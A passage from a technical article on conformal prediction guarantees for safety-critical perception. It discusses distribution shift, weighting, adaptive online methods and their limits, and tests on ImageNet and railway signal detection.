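The true average difference for the fixed-width sets was 9.8 points. The cluster gap barely differed between the two cases, because the clusters had little to do with the one feature that mattered. The search for the worst slice found low measured coverage in both cases. Among many slices, some will have low measured coverage by chance, and Braun and colleagues still saw this problem with 50,000 examples.

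The new diagnostic is better at showing a failure than at ruling one out. Apart from sampling error, its value is a lower bound, so a result near zero may mean that the second model was too weak to find the pattern. It is also an average over all inputs. The scene type described at the start, with 0% coverage on 5% of frames, produces an average difference of 9 points, which a model that recognises the scene should detect. If that scene type makes up only one frame in 1,000, the difference falls to 0.18 points. Braun and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.9 points in their estimate for perfect sets, so a test of that size would not reveal the problem.

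### Recht's objection and Hullman's answer

In early 2024, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned whether marginal guarantees are worth having. He mainly argues that a decision-maker needs to know about the case at hand, whereas the guarantee concerns how often an algorithm succeeds in the long run. Assumption-free coverage for the case at hand is impossible, and high confidence about a specific interval requires a very large calibration set. Recht also complains that researchers concentrate on coverage and neglect interval width. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, summarised and answered the criticism in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*

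Recht also argues that people can often correct a bad decision later, and that when they have several chances to do so, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct".

Hullman accepts the limitations but not the conclusion. No method expresses all the uncertainty, so a prediction set's value depends on the decision and on what people would use instead. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses may consider one that a single prediction would have hidden, and the size of the set indicates how uncertain the model is about this case compared with others. Hullman adds that Recht seems to overlook calibration by class and the relaxed forms of conditional coverage. In a follow-up post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman argues for studying how people use prediction sets compared with the alternatives.

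A reader commenting on Hullman's first post noted that the coverage guarantee does not apply to single-label sets as a group, although people tend to trust those sets most. This matters especially for automated decisions. Suppose 80% of objects get a single label, which is correct 87.5% of the time, and the other 20% get all three possible labels. Overall coverage is 90%, but a planner that acts on the single labels is wrong one time in eight.

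For a vehicle, Recht's point about the case at hand is sound, but the appeal to later corrections is less so. If a pedestrian is 60 m away, a planner can revise its estimate using the next image, but at 10 m it may not have time. Hullman's reply about groups is more useful for certification because an assessor approves a system for a range of conditions, not for single frames. However, as Hullman notes in a later post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, somebody has to choose the family of groups or shifts in advance, even with the method of Gibbs and colleagues.

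### Hazards on the list and hazards nobody listed

The operational design domain is a good starting point for defining groups for hazards that the developer can name. It describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road types, weather and speeds, and each condition can become a group with its own coverage figure. The assessor can then check how many calibration examples each group has, whether they come from enough different places, and whether the list of groups includes dangerous combinations of conditions.

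Only the marginal guarantee applies to a hazard that nobody listed. If the error level is α and a group makes up a share p of inputs, the group's coverage is at least 1 − α/p. At an error level of 0.05, a group that makes up one in six inputs has at least 70% coverage, and a group that makes up one in 20 or fewer may have none.

Suppose 1% of pedestrians are pushing a bicycle. If the developer has thought of them and the vehicle can recognise them, 29 examples are enough to show at least 90% coverage for this group with 95% confidence, using the largest of the 29 errors as the radius of their discs. If nobody has thought of them, 2,995 randomly chosen pedestrians, about 30 of them pushing a bicycle, are enough for the same assurance. The largest of the 2,995 errors becomes the radius for everyone, which gives at least 99.9% coverage overall with 95% confidence, and hence at least 90% in every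 group that makes up 1% or more of pedestrians.

Finding 29 people with bicycles by random sampling also takes about 2,900 pedestrians, so the amount of recording is nearly the same. But protecting against a listed hazard enlarges only that hazard's discs, while protecting against unlisted hazards enlarges all discs, possibly so much that the vehicle can no longer drive past a bus stop. Both calculations require the hazard to be as common in operation as they assume and to look the same as it did during calibration. Neither applies to a kind of vehicle or road user that appears on the streets only after calibration.

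## Proofs for data that change after calibration

The guarantees described so far no longer apply once the data change, for example from July sunshine to November dusk. Other theorems cover changing data, but they require the developer to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, to know how large the change can be, or to learn the true answer soon after each prediction.

### Weights for a known change in the inputs

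Suppose the detector's position errors are spread evenly between 0 and 60 cm in clear weather and between 0 and 150 cm in rain. During calibration, 10% of pedestrians appear in rain. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the discs have a radius of 57 cm. They contain the true position for 96% of pedestrians in clear weather but only 38% in rain, or 90% overall. If half of the pedestrians appear in rain during operation, coverage falls to 67%.

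Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the target by giving more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. Covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes, while the distribution of the true answer for any given input stays the same. Let w(x) be the density of input x in operation divided by its density during calibration. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for rain and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for clear weather. For a new input x, calibration example i receives the share

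pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The new input gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is the smallest calibration score q for which the examples with scores up to q have a total share of at least 1 − α. If no score qualifies, the threshold is infinite. With equal ratios, this is the ordinary rank formula. In the rain example, the radius grows to 120 cm, which covers all pedestrians in clear weather and 80% in rain, or 90% overall.

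In the earlier example with nine calibration pedestrians and a target of 80%, the two largest distances were 62 and 110 cm. Suppose the developer recorded these two in rain, and rain is now four times as common relative to clear weather as it was during calibration. Only the relative size of the ratios matters, so each rain example gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1. For a new pedestrian in clear weather, the weights total 7 + 8 + 1 = 16, and 80% of that is 12.8. The examples up to 62 cm have a total weight of 11 and those up to 110 cm have 15, so the radius is 110 cm instead of 62 cm. For a new pedestrian in rain, the total is 19 and the required weight is 15.2. The nine examples have a total weight of only 15, so the prediction set is the whole plane, because two examples from rain are too few to support an 80% guarantee there.

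The proof adapts the rank argument by treating all n + 1 examples as an unordered collection, without specifying which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability, but under covariate shift, making example i the new one multiplies the joint density by w(Xᵢ), so its probability of being new is proportional to w(Xᵢ). The new score is therefore at most the weighted quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. As in the ordinary proof, replacing the unknown new score with infinity when computing the quantile does not change whether the new score exceeds the threshold.

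The ratio is rarely known, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input the probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) estimates the ratio up to a constant factor that cancels out. This needs many inputs from the new conditions but no labels for them, and a fleet of test vehicles can easily record unlabelled images. Estimating a ratio of densities is still hard for images with a million pixel values. It becomes much easier if only the frequency of a simple variable such as the weather changes, and the images within each kind of weather have the same distribution as before. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the ratio for that variable is then enough, so a forecast of the share of rainy driving could replace the classifier.

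They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using a quarter of the data for calibration and targeting 90% coverage. When they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, ordinary split conformal prediction covered only 82.2% on average over 5,000 random splits. Weighting with the true ratios gave 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios gave 91.0%. Because they created the shift themselves, they knew it met the theorem's assumption. A knocked camera mount would violate that assumption, because the same image would then correspond to a different true position.

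Weighting also makes coverage vary more between calibration sets. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 calibration pedestrians in the rain example, 900 of them in clear weather, the effective size is about 360. In the aerofoil test, coverage varied as much as it did with an unweighted calibration set of the effective size.

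The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a guarantee for the one calibration set in use, by computing the weighted quantile at a stricter level. In one of its examples, the ratio is about 21 for a rare kind of input and about 0.99 for everything else. A bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, although the rule of thumb puts the loss in effective sample size at only about a sixth. The paper reduces this gap by capping the ratio at a level chosen with a certificate, and extends the analysis to estimated ratios.

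### Wrong ratios and missing rain

In the rain example, suppose the developer expects 30% of pedestrians to appear in rain, but the true figure is 50%. The weighted radius is then 100 cm, and coverage is 83%. If the developer expects 80%, the radius is 131 cm and coverage is 94%. In general, the method reaches its target coverage under the conditions used to set the weights. Under the real conditions, coverage falls short of the target by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and real distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For 30% and 50% rain, this distance is 20 percentage points, and the actual shortfall is 7 points.

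Weighting cannot help if the calibration data contain no rain. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists the usual condition that every kind of input that can occur in operation must have had a positive probability during calibration. If rain does not meet this condition, its ratio is infinite, and the only set with a guarantee is the one that contains every answer.

Limiting the ratios in software can hide this. In the aerofoil tests, one of the two classifiers was sometimes completely certain that an input was new, which made the ratio infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no ratio could exceed 99. Suppose a developer applies the same limits to 2,000 calibration images, all from clear weather, and 2,000 new images, half of them from rain. The calibration images then have a weight of 0.5 each, or 1,000 in total, and a new image from rain has a weight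 of 99. At α = 0.1, the threshold is finite, and the prediction set for a pedestrian in rain is a disc of 59 cm, which contains the true position only 40% of the time. Without the limits, the set would have been the whole plane. An assessor should therefore ask how many ratios reached the limit and what the system does with those inputs.

### Label shift and separate thresholds

Label shift occurs when the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. For example, outside a school at eight in the morning, the detector encounters far more pedestrians than usual, but pedestrians look the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with showing that weighting also works under label shift. The weight of each calibration example is the new frequency of its label divided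 by the old frequency. Because the new object's label is unknown, the method tries each possible label in turn and uses that label's weight for the new object.

If there are only a few possible labels, a developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each one instead of estimating how often each occurs. If coverage is 95% for pedestrians, for cyclists and for signposts, it is 95% for any mixture of the three. Separate thresholds for rain and clear weather also work for any share of rain, if the vehicle can tell which weather it is in. In the rain example, they give discs with a radius of 54 cm in clear weather and 135 cm in rain, while weighting gives everyone a radius of 120 cm. Separate calibration is therefore easier to defend in a safety case than an estimated ratio when the developer can list the hazards and the vehicle can recognise them. Neither method helps if pedestrians in rain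 start to look different, for example because of a new type of reflective clothing.

### A bound on the size of the change

A developer who does not know which inputs will become more common may still be willing to assume a limit on the change. Cauchois and colleagues use such a limit to construct robust prediction sets. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes their method as assuming that the new distribution lies within a given f-divergence of the old one. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions using their ratio. The method then finds a stricter error level at which coverage reaches the target for every distribution within the limit.

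In the simplest case, the score distributions in calibration and operation differ by at most d in total variation distance. Running split conformal prediction at an error level of α − d then guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. For α = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the nominal level is 0.02, and the minimum number of calibration examples rises from 19 to 49. If d is as large as α, only the set of all possible answers keeps the guarantee. In the rain example, d is 0.24, so this method cannot support a 90% target.

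Another f-divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new distribution. The change from 10% to 50% rain has a divergence of 0.51. Keeping coverage at 90% for every change up to this size requires an error level of about 0.00023, and therefore more than 4,000 calibration examples.

| Method in the rain example | What the developer must know | Radius | Coverage with 50% rain |
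|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | Nothing about the change | 57 cm | 67% |
| Weighted, correct ratio | Share of rain in operation | 120 cm | 90% |
| Weighted, 30% rain assumed | (wrong share) | 100 cm | 83% |
| Separate thresholds | Weather for each image | 54 cm clear, 135 cm rain | 90% |
| Robust to a divergence of 0.51 | Limit on the size of the change | 150 cm | 99.9% |

The robust radius is almost as large as the largest error that ever occurs, because the method has to allow for changes that specifically make the worst cases more common. A shift towards rain is milder than that. The limit on the size of the shift is also an assumption. Gibbs and Candès note that this approach has no data from which to estimate that size.

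### The total-variation bound

Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage without assuming anything about how the data change. The developer gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with larger weights for examples that seem more like the coming conditions, such as recent ones. With pᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1), the weighted threshold satisfies

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ).

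Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the scores in their actual order and their distribution after the new example swaps places with example i. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so every dᵢ is zero.

In the proof of the bound, a score is extreme if it lies above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the whole list. The extreme scores in any list have a total weight of at most α. The proof swaps the new example with the one at a position chosen at random according to the weights. If swaps did not change the distribution, the new example would be extreme with probability at most α. Each swap can change that probability by at most dᵢ, and averaging the dᵢ by weight gives the sum in the bound.

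For independent data, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. If the distribution drifts by at most ε from one example to the next, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, that is 2 percentage points. A smaller ρ reduces the loss by giving old data less weight, but it also leaves fewer effective examples. However many examples the developer collects, the threshold is finite only if the nominal error level is at least 1 − ρ. At ε = 0.0001, the bound therefore cannot guarantee a total miss rate below about 2.8%, whatever the value of ρ.

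After a sudden change, the loss is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of examples since the change. With ρ = 0.99, the bound is 37 percentage points after 100 examples and 0.7 points after 500.

In tests on Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues used full conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%. Weighting the data with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage over 3,444 time points from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the same data, coverage without weights was 89.9%, which shows that the change over time had caused the loss of coverage. They also trained and calibrated the unweighted method on votes from 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone, and it covered only 74.3% of the other 1,957 counties.

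The bound explains why conformal prediction often works tolerably well on data that are not quite exchangeable, but a developer can seldom calculate it. The distances in the bound involve the distribution of a new example whose label is still unknown. For raw images, even large samples would not help much, because two collections of photographs share no images and so appear completely different, however similar the conditions were. The distance between two distributions of scores is easier to estimate, but this requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and a developer who has those can calibrate on them directly. Barber and colleagues expect users to rely on qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that change is gradual. They add that if new data do not resemble the old data at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

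The coverage loss is also added to the error level, which is a problem for strict targets. A loss of one percentage point raises a 10% bound on the miss rate to 11%, but it raises a 0.1% bound to 1.1%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the bound from misses to other loss functions.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès need no knowledge of the change in advance, but their method has to learn after each prediction whether the set contained the truth. It starts with an error level α₁, usually the target α, and then applies the update

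αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small positive step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the error level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore balance one miss.

The proof that the long-run miss rate approaches α takes only a few lines. By convention, the set contains every answer if αₜ is below 0, and it is empty if αₜ is above 1. A single update changes αₜ by less than γ. Once αₜ is negative, the next set cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Once it is above 1, the next set must miss, so αₜ falls. Hence αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

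αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.

Dividing by γT and rearranging shows that the miss rate differs from α by (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), again with t = T. Since αₜ₊₁ is bounded,

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows. The argument does not use probability, so it holds for any sequence of inputs and answers, even one an adversary chose.

With the values above, the bound is 181/T. For a detector that makes ten predictions per second, this guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 predictions, or about half an hour. The limit on excess misses is much tighter. Because αₜ can't fall below −γ, the number of misses since the start never exceeds αT by more than 21.

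However, those 21 misses can be consecutive. Suppose the vehicle enters fog, and every score is suddenly larger than all the calibration scores. Starting from an error level of 0.1, the detector misses 23 times in a row before the level becomes negative. This takes 2.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres. If an easy stretch of road has already raised the error level close to 1, the misses continue for about 22 seconds. This is consistent with the long-run theorem because the earlier hits make up for the later misses.

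The step size determines how quickly the method reacts and how much it fluctuates. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 and tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, recomputing the scores from the last 1,250 trading days at every step. They present four stocks for which a fixed error level clearly failed, among them Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Averaging over two years is sensible for financial forecasts, but it gives little information about coverage during the few seconds that matter on a road.

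### A useless rule that meets the same target

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that a guarantee for the next prediction is impossible for arbitrary sequences, because the next answer may be unrelated to the past. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the weaker guarantee that remains, which is average coverage over the stream. Even a rule that ignores the data can satisfy this guarantee.

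An example is the earlier rule that returns every answer 90% of the time, run on a repeating schedule of nine sets containing every answer and then an empty one. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) analyses a similar rule, which uses the widest set for the first 90% of steps and the narrowest for the rest, and shows that its miss rate after T steps is within 1/T of the target. After an hour of ten predictions per second, this bound is 0.003 percentage points, while the bound for adaptive conformal inference is 0.5 points. Judged by long-run coverage alone, the useless rule is the better method. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a periodic version of it as an experimental baseline to show how little the coverage figure alone reveals.

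Adaptive conformal inference can end up following this rule. In the fog example, once the error level becomes negative, the detector returns all answers until the level is positive again. It then misses, and returns all answers for about nine more images. This cycle continues for as long as the fog lasts, unless the developer also replaces the old calibration scores with new ones. The planner would alternately receive a region covering the whole road and a disc in the wrong place, yet the logged coverage would be exactly 90%.

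To tell good methods from useless ones, researchers also measure regret, which is the total penalty for a method's thresholds minus the total for the best fixed threshold in hindsight, using the lopsided penalty from quantile regression. The useless rule's regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps. But Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) remark in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a bound on regret alone does not imply a bound on coverage. An assessor would need to see both bounds and the sizes of the sets over time.

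### The need for prompt true labels

The update requires errₜ, which can only be computed from the true answer. For a stock's volatility, that answer is public by the end of the day. During a drive, however, there is no source for the true answer about whether an object the car passed was a pedestrian, or exactly where that person stood. People can label the recorded images later, but the labels arrive days after the drive, too late to adjust its error level. They are more useful for a new calibration set.

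Forecasts are a partial exception. If a planner predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, it can compare the prediction with the detector's report one second later. At ten images per second, ten further misses can accumulate before the first correction. The comparison treats the detector's report as the truth. If the detector places every pedestrian half a metre too far away, the forecast and the check contain the same error, and the update records a hit. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, the update receives no errₜ for that pedestrian.

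Robots that predict their own motion have an advantage, since they can check each prediction a moment later by measuring where they are. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust a robot's safety margin this way in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combining the update with an adaptive score. Their controller plans several steps ahead, before the errors of those forecasts can be measured, so it estimates them from the errors of earlier forecasts of the present moment.

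### Control theory and decaying steps

Later methods usually update the threshold directly instead of the error level:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(errₜ − α).

A miss raises the threshold and a hit lowers it. This is a simple feedback controller, like a thermostat that turns up the heating when a room is too cold. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani published in 2023, extends the idea to PID controllers, which are common in industry and respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the trend. As Gui and colleagues summarise it, the conformal version combines the threshold update with a correction for the accumulated excess of misses and a forecast of future scores. The forecast can enlarge the sets before a predictable change such as dusk, whereas the simple update can do so only after a miss. Other successors adjust the step size automatically or combine several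 predictors with different step sizes, but all these methods still learn from observed misses.

A fixed step size makes coverage unstable even if the data distribution never changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this for independent draws from one distribution, a fixed model and a rational α. Under these conditions, the threshold infinitely often falls so low that coverage is zero, and infinitely often rises so high that coverage is 100%. This happens because a long enough run of hits pushes the threshold to its minimum, and a long enough run of chance misses pushes it to its maximum.

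Their solution is to let the steps shrink over time. For scores between 0 and B and steps that never increase, the miss rate after T predictions satisfies

|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η₁)/(η_T T)

for any data sequence. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold also converges to the correct quantile. The coverage of each new set then approaches the target, provided that the scores are continuous. The steps must shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, so the threshold can reach the right value from anywhere, but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, so that the fluctuations die out. Steps of t^(−0.6) satisfy both conditions.

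Decaying steps give a looser long-run bound and a slower reaction to change. With B = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 5 percentage points for steps of t^(−0.6) and 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05. By step 10,000, the decaying step has shrunk to 0.004. If the correct threshold then rises by 0.3, catching up takes at least 7 misses with the fixed step and at least 84 with the decaying one. The developer can reset the step size after a suspected change, and a more general version of the theorem still holds if resets become rare enough.

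Angelopoulos and colleagues compared decaying steps with a fixed step on electricity demand and on 45,000 shuffled ImageNet pictures. The coverage of the individual sets, estimated on held-out data, stayed close to 90% with decaying steps but swung widely with the fixed step. Yet the average coverage over the last 1,000 predictions looked steadier with the fixed step, because that method produces overly large sets after a chance series of misses. A plot of recent coverage in a safety report can therefore look best for the method with the least reliable individual sets.

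### The cost of a strict long-run limit

In November 2026, Gui and colleagues determined how far a long-run limit on misses is compatible with good individual prediction sets. They require the number of misses to stay within κT^(1−β) of its target αT at every time T and for every data sequence. A larger β means a stricter limit, and adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step corresponds to β = 1. They ask how well a method under this limit can do if the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. They measure this by counting how often the true value falls in only one of two sets, the method's set and an ideal set whose coverage is exactly 1 − α given the past.

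Learning an unknown distribution leads to on the order of √T disagreements, even without a limit. The limit does not change this rate for β up to 1/2. For larger β, the number of disagreements is of order T^β, and no algorithm can avoid this, because even ideal sets have a random number of misses. For α = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the standard deviation of that number is 30. With κ = 0.5, the limit allows a deviation of 50 misses if β = 0.5, but only 8 if β = 0.7. To stay within 8, a method must keep overriding ideal sets.

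A simple algorithm achieves the best possible rate. It runs split conformal prediction with all past observations as its calibration set, except that it returns every answer if one more miss would break the upper limit, and an empty set if one more hit would break the lower limit. For adaptive conformal inference with steps chosen for the same limit, the number of disagreements is of order T^((1+β)/2) when the score density is bounded above and away from zero. For β = 0.5, making a run 100 times as long produces about 32 times as many disagreements, compared with 10 times as many for the simple algorithm. Simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 steps match these rates.

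Only the upper limit on misses matters for safety, so a developer can drop the lower one. No vehicle should deliberately return an empty set because it has recently missed too few pedestrians. Gui and colleagues also treat unequal limits, and their result implies that without a lower limit, the penalty stays of order √T however strict the upper limit is. The lower limit, which a safety case doesn't need, therefore causes most of the conflict between the two goals.

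These rates compare methods on data that do not change. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, study independent observations whose distribution changes abruptly or drifts gradually. Their algorithm tests for changes and updates its calibration set when it detects one. The distance between each set's coverage and the target, summed over time, is as small as any method can make it, up to a logarithmic factor. This is closer to what an assessor wants than a long-run average, because periods of coverage above the target can't cancel out periods below it. But the theorem requires independence, which consecutive video images lack, and the algorithm has no guarantee for arbitrary sequences. Gui and colleagues list as an open question how to keep sets informative and well calibrated under drift while also enforcing a limit that holds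 for every sequence.

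## Tests on ImageNet and on railway, road and runway images

A proof establishes how often prediction sets contain the truth, but not how large the sets are with a real detector. Researchers measure their size on recorded images. They usually shuffle one collection, calibrate on one part and count how often the sets miss the truth on the rest. Shuffling makes the images exchangeable, so the observed coverage should be close to the target, and the size of the sets is more informative.

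Small deviations from the target are normal. With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test examples and a target of 90%, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points across random splits, so 88% or 92% would not be unusual.

### ImageNet at strict error levels

Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, asked whether conformal prediction can support the low error rates that safety-critical applications require. They tested state-of-the-art classifiers on ImageNet and found that it "fails to deliver the required guarantees". The coverage theorem still holds, but the prediction sets become too large to use at strict error levels.

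They back this up with a link to top-k accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the k labels that the classifier ranks highest. A short calculation shows why the two are connected. With the softmax score, a prediction set always consists of the highest-ranked labels. If it contains the true label and has at most k members, the true label is among the top k. Hence

coverage ≤ top-k accuracy + share of sets with more than k labels.

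If a classifier has a top-5 accuracy of 98% and the target coverage is 99.9%, at least 1.9% of the sets must have more than five labels. In practice the share is much larger, because the classifier's scores don't show which images need the long sets. The threshold has to be low enough for the worst cases, which also enlarges the sets for many ordinary images.

Labelling errors make this worse. If annotators gave more than one image in 1,000 a wrong label that the classifier rightly ranks near the bottom, sets with 99.9% coverage have to be long enough to include some of those labels. A pedestrian detector with three labels can't produce long sets, but its sets can still be useless, because {pedestrian, cyclist, signpost} excludes nothing.

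Newer methods have improved the prediction sets but have not removed this limit. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) balances a small average set size against a high share of sets with only one label. Its tests include two versions of ImageNet. A planner can act more easily on a single label, but an assessor still needs a separate error rate for the single-label sets.

*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) makes full conformal prediction fast enough for ImageNet. The paper estimates that refitting the classifier by ordinary training for each of the 1,000 possible labels would take about 500 seconds per image. Its method starts from CLIP, a model trained on images and text that can score labels it has not been specifically trained on. A first conformal step with an error level of 0.005 discards the implausible labels. The full method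 then examines the rest at an error level of α − 0.005, so the two miss rates add up to at most α. This filtering and a quick way of updating the classifier reduce the time to about 30 milliseconds per image.

The table shows their results on ImageNet with 16,000 labelled images. Each entry gives the coverage, the average number of labels per set and the share of sets with exactly one label.

| Method | Accuracy of the top label | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 |
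|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only, CLIP unchanged | 68.7% | 90.0%, 2.8, 29% | 95.0%, 5.5, 15% |
| Split: half for training, half for calibration | 72.5% | 90.0%, 2.3, 37% | 95.0%, 4.2, 20% |
| Full conformal with discarded labels | 72.9% | 90.3%, 2.5, 47% | 95.4%, 5.7, 28% |

The top-k calculation is optimistic, as the split method's results show. With a top-1 accuracy of 72.5% and a coverage of 90%, at least 17.5% of the sets need more than one label, but 63% of the split method's sets did not have exactly one label. The full method produces more single-label sets, but at α = 0.05 its sets are larger on average than the split method's because it gives very large sets to uncertain images. Its main advantage is more stable coverage. Over 11 datasets with 50 random calibration sets each, its coverage was no more than half a percentage point below the 95% target in 89% of runs, compared with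 80% for the split method.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu state that their quick update breaks the theoretical guarantee, because it treats calibration images and new images slightly differently. With only four labelled images per class, coverage averaged 88.2% over ten datasets, below the 90% target. An exact refit gave 88.3%, so the quick update was not the main cause, and they leave the shortfall unexplained. They tested only the two error levels in the table. Halving the error level more than doubled the average set size, so at an error level of 0.001 this classifier's sets would probably be too large to be useful, though a more accurate classifier would give smaller ones.

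### How developers calibrate a detected box

In these tests, each image has one label. A detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and may report too many boxes or too few. The developer has to decide which reported box belongs to which true box before computing a nonconformity score.

The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the value is 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm, an assignment procedure, then finds the best overall pairing of reported and true boxes, and only pairs above a minimum overlap count as detections.

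If this minimum is strict, only accurate detections remain in the calibration set, so the margins are smaller but the guarantee covers fewer objects. During operation there are no true boxes to compare with, so there is no way to tell whether the guarantee applies to a box reported to the planner.

For each matched pair, the developer measures how far the true box extends beyond the reported one on the left, top, right and bottom. These errors are negative on sides where the reported box already reaches far enough. Calibration turns the errors into margins, and the prediction set is the reported box enlarged by those margins. It should contain the whole true box with probability 1 − α.

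One could apply the Bonferroni correction again and calibrate each side separately with an error level of α/4, so that the four miss rates add up to at most α. With α = 0.1 and 999 matched boxes, each margin is the 975th smallest error for its side. The coverage is 90% if misses on the four sides never coincide and 97.5% if they always do, in which case the boxes are larger than necessary.

In their railway study, Andéol and colleagues instead use the largest of the four errors as a single score. A box with errors of 3, −2, 5 and 1 pixels scores 5. The enlarged box contains the true box exactly when this score is at most the threshold, so the rank proof applies without any correction. With 999 boxes, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. The minimum number of calibration boxes falls from 39 to 9. However, all four sides get the same margin, even if the detector usually errs at the top.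 Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, uses a copula, a statistical model of how the four errors depend on each other, and obtains smaller regions on popular benchmarks.

The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the reported width and height. De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of box calibration in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*, with pedestrian detection as their example. They preferred fixed margins because, as Andéol and colleagues explain, a pedestrian close to the camera has a large box, and a proportional margin would be so large that the result is of little use to a vehicle. The pedestrian paper also reports coverage with 95% error margins, which is good practice for a safety case because the reader can see how much of a deviation could be chance.

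### Railway signals on 41 lines

High-speed trains in France display signals inside the cab, but this is too expensive for the whole network. On secondary lines, drivers must watch for signals beside the track, and a camera system could help them. The exploratory study *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used 1,395 images from 25 lines. Among the signals that the detector found, only 10.6% lay entirely inside the reported box. Adding fixed margins to the boxes raised this to 92.1%, and proportional margins raised it to 89.4%, for a target of 90%. The proportional margins more than doubled the area of the boxes.

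Even a good detector can have a low starting figure, because one trained to match the true box will be slightly too tight about as often as slightly too wide. If each side were too tight half the time, independently of the others, only one box in 16 would contain the whole object.

The larger study by Andéol and colleagues uses 3,414 images with 3,508 signals, taken from videos of 41 lines. A detector with a low confidence threshold selected frames at least five seconds apart, and people then marked every visible signal. This selection probably favours the method, because a signal the detector missed is included only if something else in the frame triggered the detector. Hard-to-detect signals may therefore be rarer in the images than on the actual lines.

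The experiments used the detectors YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet. The first set used them as other developers had trained them, with 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. In the second, YOLOv5m and DETR were trained further on 1,414 railway images, which left 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The error level was 0.1 throughout. Reported boxes needed a confidence of at least 0.3, and matches needed an overlap of at least 0.3.

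Coverage of the detected signals ranged from 92% to 100%, depending on the detector and the score. The single maximum score usually gave smaller boxes than the Bonferroni correction. For DiffusionDet with fixed margins, it reduced coverage from 96% to 92% and the average enlargement factor of the sides from 1.88 to 1.53.

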